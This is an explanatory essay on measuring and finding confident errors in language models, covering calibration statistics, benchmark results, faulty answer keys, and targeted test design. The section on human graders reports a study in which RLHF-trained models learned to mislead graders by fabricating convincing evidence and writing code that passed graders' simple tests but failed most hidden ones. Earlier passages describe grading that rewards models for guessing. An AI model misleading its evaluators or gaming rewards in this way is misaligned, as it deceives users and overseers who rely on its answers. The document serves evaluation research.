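An evaluator who already suspects the right topic needs far fewer questions to confirm that the model is overconfident there. If the model's 95% confidence were justified on the tax questions, the chance of three wrong answers in a row would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Three well-chosen questions can therefore show overconfidence that thousands of random ones might only suggest.

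An evaluator may instead want to know whether accuracy is slightly lower than claimed across the board. The number of questions needed to tell a claimed accuracy p₀ from a true accuracy p₁ is approximately

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The constant 1.96 sets a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of rejecting the claim when the true accuracy is p₁.

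| Claimed accuracy | True accuracy | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | about 315 |
| 99% | 98% | about 980 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | about 9,900 |

In the last two rows, the true error rate is double the claimed one, and the test needs enough questions to produce, on average, about 10 errors at the claimed rate and 20 at the true rate. As models improve, each error takes more questions to find. A test of 1,000 questions is ample for a system that is right 90% of the time, but it provides very little evidence about whether a system is right 99.9% or 99.8% of the time.

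These figures apply to testing one model against a fixed claim. Comparing two models on separate sets of questions takes more questions, about 690 per model to tell 90% from 85%. The figures also hold only if the questions are drawn independently from those the model will face in use. Ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten questions, because a model that fails one will probably fail the rest.

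### Calibration within many overlapping groups

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a standard of calibration that a model can't meet by letting its errors in different groups cancel out. They were concerned about discrimination by algorithms that predict, for example, whether someone will repay a mortgage. Such an algorithm could give every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying. Its predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but much too low for the members who are good risks. The model in the running example makes a similar mistake by giving every question the same 95% confidence, which is too high for the tax questions.

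Their standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group in a collection C. The groups can overlap, so a single question might belong to "tax", "Portugal", "questions with a date in the answer" and "tax questions about Portugal". For every group S and every level of confidence v, the accuracy of the answers in S that the model gave with confidence v must be within a tolerance α of v:

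|accuracy(S, v) − v| ≤ α

The formal definition also allows for a small fraction of exceptions.

The collection can be very large, but it can't include every possible group. Any model's wrong answers form a group with 0% accuracy, so a model could meet the standard for every group only by predicting every outcome perfectly. Someone who picks out a bad group after seeing the results also can't tell a real weakness from bad luck. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require that a simple computation can determine each group's members from information available beforehand. For a language model, this means grouping the questions without looking at how its answers were marked.

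They prove that an algorithm can learn a multicalibrated predictor from a number of examples that grows no faster than

log |C| / (α^(11/2) γ^(3/2))

where |C| is the number of groups and γ is the smallest group's share of all cases. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this bound. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because their general algorithm has to search through the groups. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can avoid a substantial cost for large collections in every case.

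Auditing a finished model is simpler than training one. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of answers an evaluator needs from each group to estimate every group's accuracy to within ε, with a chance of at most δ that any of the estimates is further off:

n = ln(2|C| / δ) / (2ε²)

With ε at five percentage points and δ at 5%, testing one group requires about 740 answers, and testing a thousand groups requires about 2,120 answers per group. Collecting that many is difficult for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of all questions, a random sample needs about 212,000 questions to include 2,120 from that group.

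Finding large gaps takes much less data. An evaluator who wants only to find gaps like the 95-point one could set ε at 50 points, and then 22 answers per group are enough, even with a thousand groups. If a group makes up one question in twenty, about 440 random questions would include 22 from that group. So finding the pocket in the running example takes few questions if the country's tax questions are on the evaluator's list of groups. Drawing up that list requires some idea of how training goes wrong.

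Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show that one can adjust an existing predictor's probabilities to make it multicalibrated, with almost no loss of accuracy. Adjusting a language model this way would lower its stated confidence on the tax questions, which would warn users, but the answers would still be wrong.

### What a tester can detect with more access

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, approach the same problem as a game. A tester receives a case and its outcome, such as a patient and whether the patient survived for five years. The outcome is either the real one or the result of a weighted coin toss based on the predicted probability. The predictor passes if every tester in a given class accepts real and simulated outcomes at nearly the same rate:

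|P(tester accepts a real outcome) − P(tester accepts a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε

For a language model, the outcome is whether the answer is right, and the stated confidence is the probability that it is. In the running example, the coin tosses produce about 500 errors scattered over all 10,000 questions, about 25 of them on tax questions. In the real results, all 500 errors are on tax questions. A tester who accepts any case with a wrong answer accepts 5% of cases with both kinds of outcome, and so can't tell them apart. A tester who accepts only wrong answers about tax accepts 5% of cases with real outcomes and 0.25% with simulated ones. This second tester has the same data as the first, but can detect the problem by looking at tax separately.

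Dwork and colleagues then vary how much the tester can see of the predictor:

1. With no access, the tester sees only cases and outcomes.
2. With sample access, the tester also sees the predicted probability for each case.
3. With oracle access, the tester can ask for predictions on any other case, including invented ones.
4. With code access, the tester can read the program itself.

Passing with sample access is essentially equivalent to being multicalibrated. Passing with no access is closer to multi-accuracy, a weaker standard under which each group's average prediction need only match its average outcome.

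Testing is significantly stronger with oracle access, which lets testers query the predictor directly. With sample access, a predictor can satisfy every tester while being only moderately more complex than the testers. Dwork and colleagues prove that this is not true of oracle or code access, under plausible assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. They take this as scientific support for letting auditors query an algorithm directly instead of only giving them a file of its past predictions. Courts in the United States often use risk scores of this kind, so the argument applies to tools already in use.

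Anyone who can use a chatbot has oracle access to its answers. An evaluator can change the country in a tax question and see whether the model's confidence changes. But more queries or samples don't show whether the answers are correct, so the evaluator still has to look up the tax rules.

### Results for frontier models

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has become a common test of calibration as well as knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced it, describes 2,500 questions at the frontier of dozens of academic subjects, each with a short answer that is easy to verify. Scale, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, gives a calibration error for most entries on its leaderboard (Scale Labs, *Humanity's Last Exam*). It asks each model for an answer and a confidence, then calculates the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives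 large gaps more weight than ECE does.

In late 2026, the leading model on Humanity's Last Exam had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points, while the runner-up had 46.5% and 20 points. As of May 2026, Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* names some of the earlier entries.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
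| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |

The last column is the sum of the two before it. An average gap can't be larger than the root mean square gap, so a model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its calibration error.

When the test first came out, Scale reported accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points. The errors have since fallen a long way, but this doesn't show that models have become much better at judging their own answers. A model that always states 93% confidence has a calibration error of 85 points when it is right 8% of the time and 38 points when it is right 55% of the time. The leading model's figures are compatible with an average confidence as high as 94%. The runner-up is better evidence of progress, since it has nearly the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview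 and less than half the calibration error.

HLE also makes models look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use. Its organisers accepted a question for review only if several frontier models got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. In the running example, the same filter would leave only the 500 tax questions, and a perfectly calibrated model would appear to have a calibration error of 95 points. The effect is probably weaker for models released after the filtering, but they may share some of their predecessors' mistakes.

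AA-Omniscience measures confidence by whether a model chooses to answer at all. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt asks the model to answer only if it is confident and explains that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. A second model then sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). The benchmark has two main measures besides accuracy:

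index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model's expected score is highest if it answers when its chance of being right is above 50% and abstains when it is below. The index doesn't distinguish a model with 60% confidence in an answer from one with 99% confidence.

The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, instead defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. Under that definition, the 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination rate it reports for Gemini 3 Pro Preview would add up to more than 100%. Under the correct definition, the model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions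 it failed to get right, or about 40% of all questions.

When the index launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, because it abstained more often instead of answering incorrectly. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%.

The scores are now much higher. On the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its index of 46 implies that about 22% of its responses are wrong, which is roughly two-thirds of the questions it fails to get right. For Carbon that share, the hallucination rate, is 11%. Combined with its index, this implies that Carbon answers about 59% of the questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly.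 Leaving partial answers aside, about one in four of Fable's answers is wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's. For an evaluator worried about confident errors, this difference should matter more than which model has the highest accuracy.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by rarely answering. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three on the index, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly. In September 2026, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on the previous version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

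A wrong answer on this benchmark is close to what an evaluator is looking for, because the model gave it after an explicit invitation to abstain. But each published score comes from a single pass, so it doesn't show whether the model would give the same wrong answer again. Jackson and colleagues found that the index hardly changed over ten runs for a sample of models, but different questions could have been wrong in each run.

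### When the answer key is wrong

All these measures treat the answer key as correct, but some keys contain many mistakes. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence, but one in ten answers in the key is wrong. The evaluator will mark about a tenth of the model's right answers as errors, so the model will appear to be right only 85.5% of the time. The mistakes in the key alone make it look overconfident by 9.5 points.

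HLE has problems of this kind. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions with subject experts and AI models, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and classing the remaining 689 as uncertain. Some revisions fixed unclear wording or faulty explanations, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revisions, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong.

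Some of that gain may be circular. Zhai and colleagues used frontier models to flag suspect answers and propose repairs, which could have moved the answer key towards the answers such models tend to produce. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

An earlier audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation, covered only HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the verdict on the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also relied on an AI system, which searched the literature, together with independent experts.

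Ríos links the high error rate to the rule that frontier models had to fail a question before it could enter the test. For example, suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer in the key, and the models correctly answer 90% of the rest. The filter keeps only 95 of the 950 sound questions. It keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly appears to have failed. About a third of the questions in the final test then have a wrong answer in the key, compared with 5% of those submitted. Any test that selects for questions models get wrong will collect faulty questions in this way unless someone checks them afterwards.

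Benchmark makers have started to repair their tests. HLE now has a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for use once models reach what Scale calls the noise ceiling of the original. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and argues that a set this large should keep the variation between runs low. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) found incorrect answers in the key and replaced the set with 1,000 filtered and corrected questions. With fewer questions, the margin of error for a model that is right half the time grows from about 1.5 points to about 3.1, and the chance that the test includes at least one example of a kind of error that affects 1 question in 1,000 falls from 99% to 63%.

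In a search for consistent errors, a faulty answer key matters most when the model is very accurate. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and 2% of the answers in the key are wrong. The model and the key will disagree on about 3% of the questions, and the key will be wrong in about two-thirds of those cases. An evaluator who finds a confident "error" should therefore check the answer in an independent source before blaming the model. This won't catch cases where the model and the key give the same wrong answer, because the evaluator will have marked those answers as right.

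## How training produces confident errors, and which questions to test

A random audit can easily miss a small cluster of errors that a few well-chosen questions would expose. Evaluators therefore need reasons to test particular questions, and many of those reasons come from how developers train language models.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model to answer questions and follow instructions, often using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Both stages can produce confident errors, but on different kinds of question.

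### Falsehoods common in the training text

If most documents on a subject repeat the same mistake, that mistake is the most likely continuation, so a model that predicts text well will reproduce it. *TruthfulQA* (2021) calls such errors imitative falsehoods and says they are unlikely to disappear as models grow. Its questions need no specialised knowledge, yet the large models of 2021 answered them much less truthfully than people did.

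Later training has removed some of these errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) credits post-training with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Famous misconceptions are probably the easiest to remove, because developers can list them and train the model against them. Nobody has a similar list for every medical specialty or tax code. *TruthfulQA* warns that a strong score does not imply truthfulness in a specialised domain. Its questions have also been public since 2021, so a recent model may have seen them in training.

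An evaluator can also test for common false answers in the field where people will use the model. Useful topics include medical advice that regulators have withdrawn, findings from retracted papers, and rules that changed so recently that most text still gives the old version. The evaluator writes a question on each topic and records the correct answer and the common false one in advance. If a tax deadline moved from 31 March to 30 April, for example, a model that answers 31 March has probably learned the old rule, while one that answers 12 June has made some other mistake.

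The test also needs questions on related facts that most sources get right. If the model fails those just as often, false training text does not explain the errors. The answer key should come from a primary source, such as a statute, because a web search may return the same false claim the model learned.

### Facts with no pattern to learn

Cleaner text would not remove every error. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every statement in the training text is true. They compare writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid, and they show that any language model can act as such a judge. It accepts an answer if its probability for that answer is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers. They test the judge on a mixture, half of it true statements and half random wrong ones, and derive a lower limit on the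 model's own error rate:

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small.

Suppose the question is someone's birthday, and nothing in the training text helps the model work it out. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. The judge can only guess, so it is wrong half the time. If δ is zero, the model's error rate must be at least 1 − 0.003, or 99.7%, the same as if it picked a date at random.

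The lowest error rate to expect from a pretrained model on birthday questions depends on how many birthdays its training text mentions only once. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of the questions wrong. The single mentions matter because we can use them to estimate how many other birthdays the text leaves out. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

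These errors are often random, however. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates, which resampling would catch. Asking about obscure facts is a good way to find wrong answers, but the errors are consistent only if something makes one wrong answer stand out, such as a more famous person with the same name.

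Errors can also arise because a model is badly suited to a task. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time, although there is only one. Models process words as tokens, which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out and counts correctly. An evaluator who saw only DeepSeek-V3's answers might wrongly assume that either 2 or 3 was right.

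### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, grade answers this way.

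Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 60% it loses 0.6 points, so it should abstain. The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, but that is a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from 67%. The AA-Omniscience index corresponds to t = 0.5.

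*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds evidence from real models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy. When the questions include the scoring rules, GPT-5-mini is the more accurate of the two.

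Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the change. This result supports the claim that accuracy scores favour guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers pursuing those scores.

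The argument explains only why a model answers when it is unsure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But a model that is confident in a false answer has no cue to abstain. The two-answer method is a resampling check, so it would also leave consistent errors in place.

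In the running example, the model has 95% confidence in every answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the model still answers every question. It gains 9,500 points from its right answers and loses 4,500 on the tax questions, for a total of 5,000. It would have scored 9,500 by abstaining on tax, but it is as confident on those questions as on the rest, so its confidence gives it no basis for abstaining.

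Thresholds can still help an evaluator find such errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing a model's accuracy and error rate across thresholds, which avoids relying on the model's stated confidence. An evaluator could ask the same questions with t at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and look first at the wrong answers that the model still gives at 0.9. The set should include obscure facts and some questions with no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. Any specific answer to these unanswerable questions is a guess, which the evaluator can spot without an answer key.

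### Confidence after post-training

Post-training can also weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 shows this in calibration plots for multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probability GPT-4 gave to an option closely matched how often that option was right, but the match was worse afterwards.

Some of this loss of calibration may be acceptable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes post-training as reducing both hallucination and calibration. When a pretrained model hasn't learned a person's birthday, it spreads its probability over many dates, as its training objective requires. Training it to answer "I don't know" moves it away from the patterns in its training text. This is miscalibration in the paper's sense, but it helps the user. The loss does more harm when the model still answers and its confidence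 no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, link this second kind of loss to the reward. Developers usually train reasoning models by giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q as well, and subtract the Brier penalty:

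reward = o − (q − o)²

where o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence q equal to p. That expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone would not favour correct answers, because a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

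Not every calibration penalty works. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier one, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model would learn to prefer it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets from other areas, including trivia, mathematics and science.

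| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

In the second row, accuracy and calibration error add up to 100 on both sets of questions, as they would if the model stated 100% confidence in every answer. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on both sets, so it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. With the Brier penalty, the AUROC rose to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other set.

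The improvement comes mainly from the reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points. Even with the better reward, calibration error still averaged 21 points on unfamiliar datasets, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. These results come from one small model. *RL-ARC* (October 2026), a follow-up, keeps the Brier term and has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

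Any such reward depends on the answer key used in training. If the key contains the old tax deadline, the model gets the highest reward for stating it with full confidence. Evaluators should therefore test confidence on subjects unlike those the developer trained on. Developers can apply this kind of reward most easily where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, so evaluators could sensibly start with questions that an expert has to mark. Training on human approval can also reward confident wording, as the next section explains.

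### Wording that leads a model away from an answer it knows

The errors described so far mostly arise because the model has learned something false or nothing useful. A model can also give a wrong answer to a question that it answers correctly when the wording is different. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for cases where a model does this with high certainty.

The researchers first checked whether the model knew the answer to a trivia question. They showed it three worked examples, then asked the question six times, once with randomness off and five times at temperature 0.5. They counted the answer as known only if all six attempts matched the answer key exactly. Then they asked the same question after each of two new introductions. One imitated a child asking for help with a school project. The other, which contained deliberate spelling mistakes, described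 two students, Alice and Bob, who needed only a pass mark. A wrong answer after either introduction counted as an error made despite knowing the answer.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between about 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain.

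*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to a wider range of prompts, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. Between 4% and 14% of known answers turned into errors, depending on the model, dataset and type of prompt. For example, Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the original test. When told to be truthful and "meticulously accurate", it named the Arctic fox.

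The second study also used a technique called steering to test the claim that the models had stored the answers. The researchers compared a model's activations on right and wrong answers, then shifted its activations toward the pattern for right answers. Steering adds no facts about the question, so it should help mainly when the model has already stored the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on answers classified as known, and 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had got wrong all six times. The difference supports the classification, though most errors of both kinds remained.

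When models gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly, they were highly certain in 9% to 43% of cases, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Highly certain errors are a smaller share of all the questions a model could answer. For example, with realistic prompts, Mistral 7B gave wrong answers to about 9% of the real search questions it could answer. Up to 42% of those errors were highly certain, or up to roughly 4% of the questions it could answer.

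Chance does not seem to explain these cases. In the first study, 28% of the trivia errors that Mistral made with high certainty under at least one of the two introductions were high-certainty errors under both. Random sets of its errors of the same size overlapped by 5%.

However, the changed prompts contained only one worked example, while the test of knowledge used three, so some of the errors may come from having fewer examples rather than from the wording. The models were also small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

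These errors lie between random and consistent ones. Rewording a prompt can reveal them, but repeating it may never do so, because the model can be certain of its wrong answer to that wording. For the same model, the errors produced by different types of prompt overlapped by 29% to 47%. If two types produce equal numbers of errors, an evaluator who uses only one will miss between about a third and just over half of the errors that the other would reveal. The overlap between different models was much smaller, so a list of prompts that cause errors in one model is a poor guide to another.

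### Building a targeted test set

The evaluator starts by listing groups of questions that the model may get wrong because of one of these mechanisms. For a tax assistant, these might be questions about rules that changed in the past two years, countries about which little text exists, and points that popular guides often get wrong. The evaluator can add more groups from user complaints. Before seeing any answers, the evaluator should settle on a written rule for deciding which questions belong to each group.

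Each question should appear in several wordings, such as a plain version, one with irrelevant background and one from a user who assumes the false answer. The evaluator should count these as one question when calculating an error rate. If the model gives the same wrong answer to every wording, it has probably learned a falsehood. If it gets only one wording wrong, it may know the answer. If its answer changes when the same wording is repeated, the error is random.

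A test should include more questions from rare groups than their share of real use. Suppose the evaluator in the running example suspects errors in two groups, one country's tax rules and drug doses for one age group, and tests 400 questions in total.

| Group | Share of real use | Questions tested | Wrong answers | Contribution to overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rules | 5% | 100 | 100 | 5% |
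| Drug doses | 1% | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Everything else | 94% | 200 | 0 | 0% |

A quarter of the test answers are wrong, but that figure reflects the evaluator's choice of questions. To estimate the error rate in real use, the evaluator multiplies each group's error rate by its share of use and adds the results:

overall error rate = Σ W_g × e_g

where W_g is the share of group g and e_g is its error rate. This gives 5%, the true figure. The shares have to come from usage records or a careful estimate. An evaluator who believed that tax made up 10% of use would arrive at twice the true rate.

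The estimate is less precise than it looks. Even with no errors in 200 questions, the "everything else" group could still have an error rate of about 1.5%, which would bring the overall rate to about 6.4%. A single wrong answer in that group would raise the estimate by 0.47 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for each wrong answer about tax. Oversampling rare groups helps find pockets of errors, but it leaves fewer questions for measuring everything else.

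Testing many groups also creates false alarms. Suppose a model's errors are purely random, at a rate of 5%, and the evaluator tests 50 groups with 20 questions each. A particular group has only a 1.6% chance of four or more errors, which is an observed error rate of at least 20%. But the chance that at least one of the 50 groups reaches that rate is about 55%, even though no pocket exists.

The remedy is to hold back some questions from every group. If the model does badly on one group, the evaluator then asks it only that group's held-back questions. If the first result was luck, the chance of four or more errors in 20 new questions is again 1.6%. The new questions must test different facts, not be rewordings of the questions the model got wrong.

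Twenty held-back questions are plenty to detect a group of questions that the model nearly always gets wrong. If the model's true error rate on a group is only 20%, twenty questions would produce four or more errors just 59% of the time. The evaluator needs more held-back questions before dismissing such a group.

None of this reliably finds errors that nobody has a reason to suspect. An evaluator testing ChatGPT in 2025 would hardly have thought to ask whether a sheet-music website could import guitar tablature. Only the random questions in the "everything else" group could catch that error, and 200 of them would probably miss a rare one. An evaluator who has learned the same falsehood as the model will also not think to put it on the list.

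## When the graders make the same mistake

Suppose the person or AI model grading the 10,000 answers in the running example learned the same false tax rules as the model under test. This grader marks all 500 wrong answers as right, so the measured accuracy is 100%. The model states 95% confidence, so it looks underconfident by five percentage points. A developer who trusted this result might train the model to state higher confidence, including on the tax questions.

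Most graders share only some of a model's errors. If a is the model's true accuracy, T is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

measured accuracy = a × T + (1 − a) × F

An evaluator who knows T and F can work backwards to the true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − F) / (T − F)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two rates into its estimates, and notes that most existing methods either take an AI judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections. But the correction works only if the evaluator measured F on the kind of error the model makes. Suppose the grader accepts every right answer, and accepts 20% of the wrong answers on subjects other than tax. If the evaluator uses that 20% as F to correct the score of 100%, the result is (1 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), which is still 100%. The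 paper offers a version in which the rates differ between groups of answers, but the evaluator would still need independent answers about tax to set the rates for that subject.

### What human graders miss

Training on human approval can make a model's errors harder for people to spot. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then adjust the first model to score well with the second. The reward model learns whatever sways people, whether or not it relates to the truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work reporting that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A model that cannot find the right answer can therefore raise its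 reward by sounding sure of a wrong one.

Wen and colleagues tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The answer key for the reading questions came from three to five people working without a time limit, and the programs had to pass an average of 34 tests each.

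The researchers trained the reading model twice, with reward models based on different human judgements. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Incorrect verdicts overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|
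| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. After the first kind of training, the graders did worse than chance. The middle column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it failed.

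The graders put at least as much effort into checking the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers and spent slightly longer on the programs. But the trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently, whereas the earlier version sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed every test the graders wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easier to find.

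When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model misled people far less often, which suggests the reward was the cause. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and a specialist with a day would probably catch more errors than a student with ten minutes, so the percentages are weak evidence about expert review of current systems. But the incentive to mislead remains wherever developers train models on approval from people who cannot check the answers properly.

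Even without a time limit this tight, people struggle to grade answers they cannot easily check. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, up to GPT-4. They also asked people to mark model outputs as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or to say they were unsure. The outputs covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data. People accepted few enough wrong answers for the models to be used safely only on easy additions and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty. Anyone can check an anagram by comparing the letters, but checking a claim about the largest city near Toronto requires a map and population figures.

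The participants could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more answers to those questions. Most participants were not experts. The later models also replaced many of the earlier models' non-answers with plausible wrong answers, so graders had more errors to catch.

Researchers have since asked experts to assess newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. When the models wrote their own answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, which measures how well an answer matches the experts' reference answer. Correctness and relevance to the question were negatively correlated (rank correlation −0.46). Only about half of the legal provisions the models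 cited were correct, and the rest were wrong or did not exist. A reader who judged these answers by their relevance would miss many of the errors.

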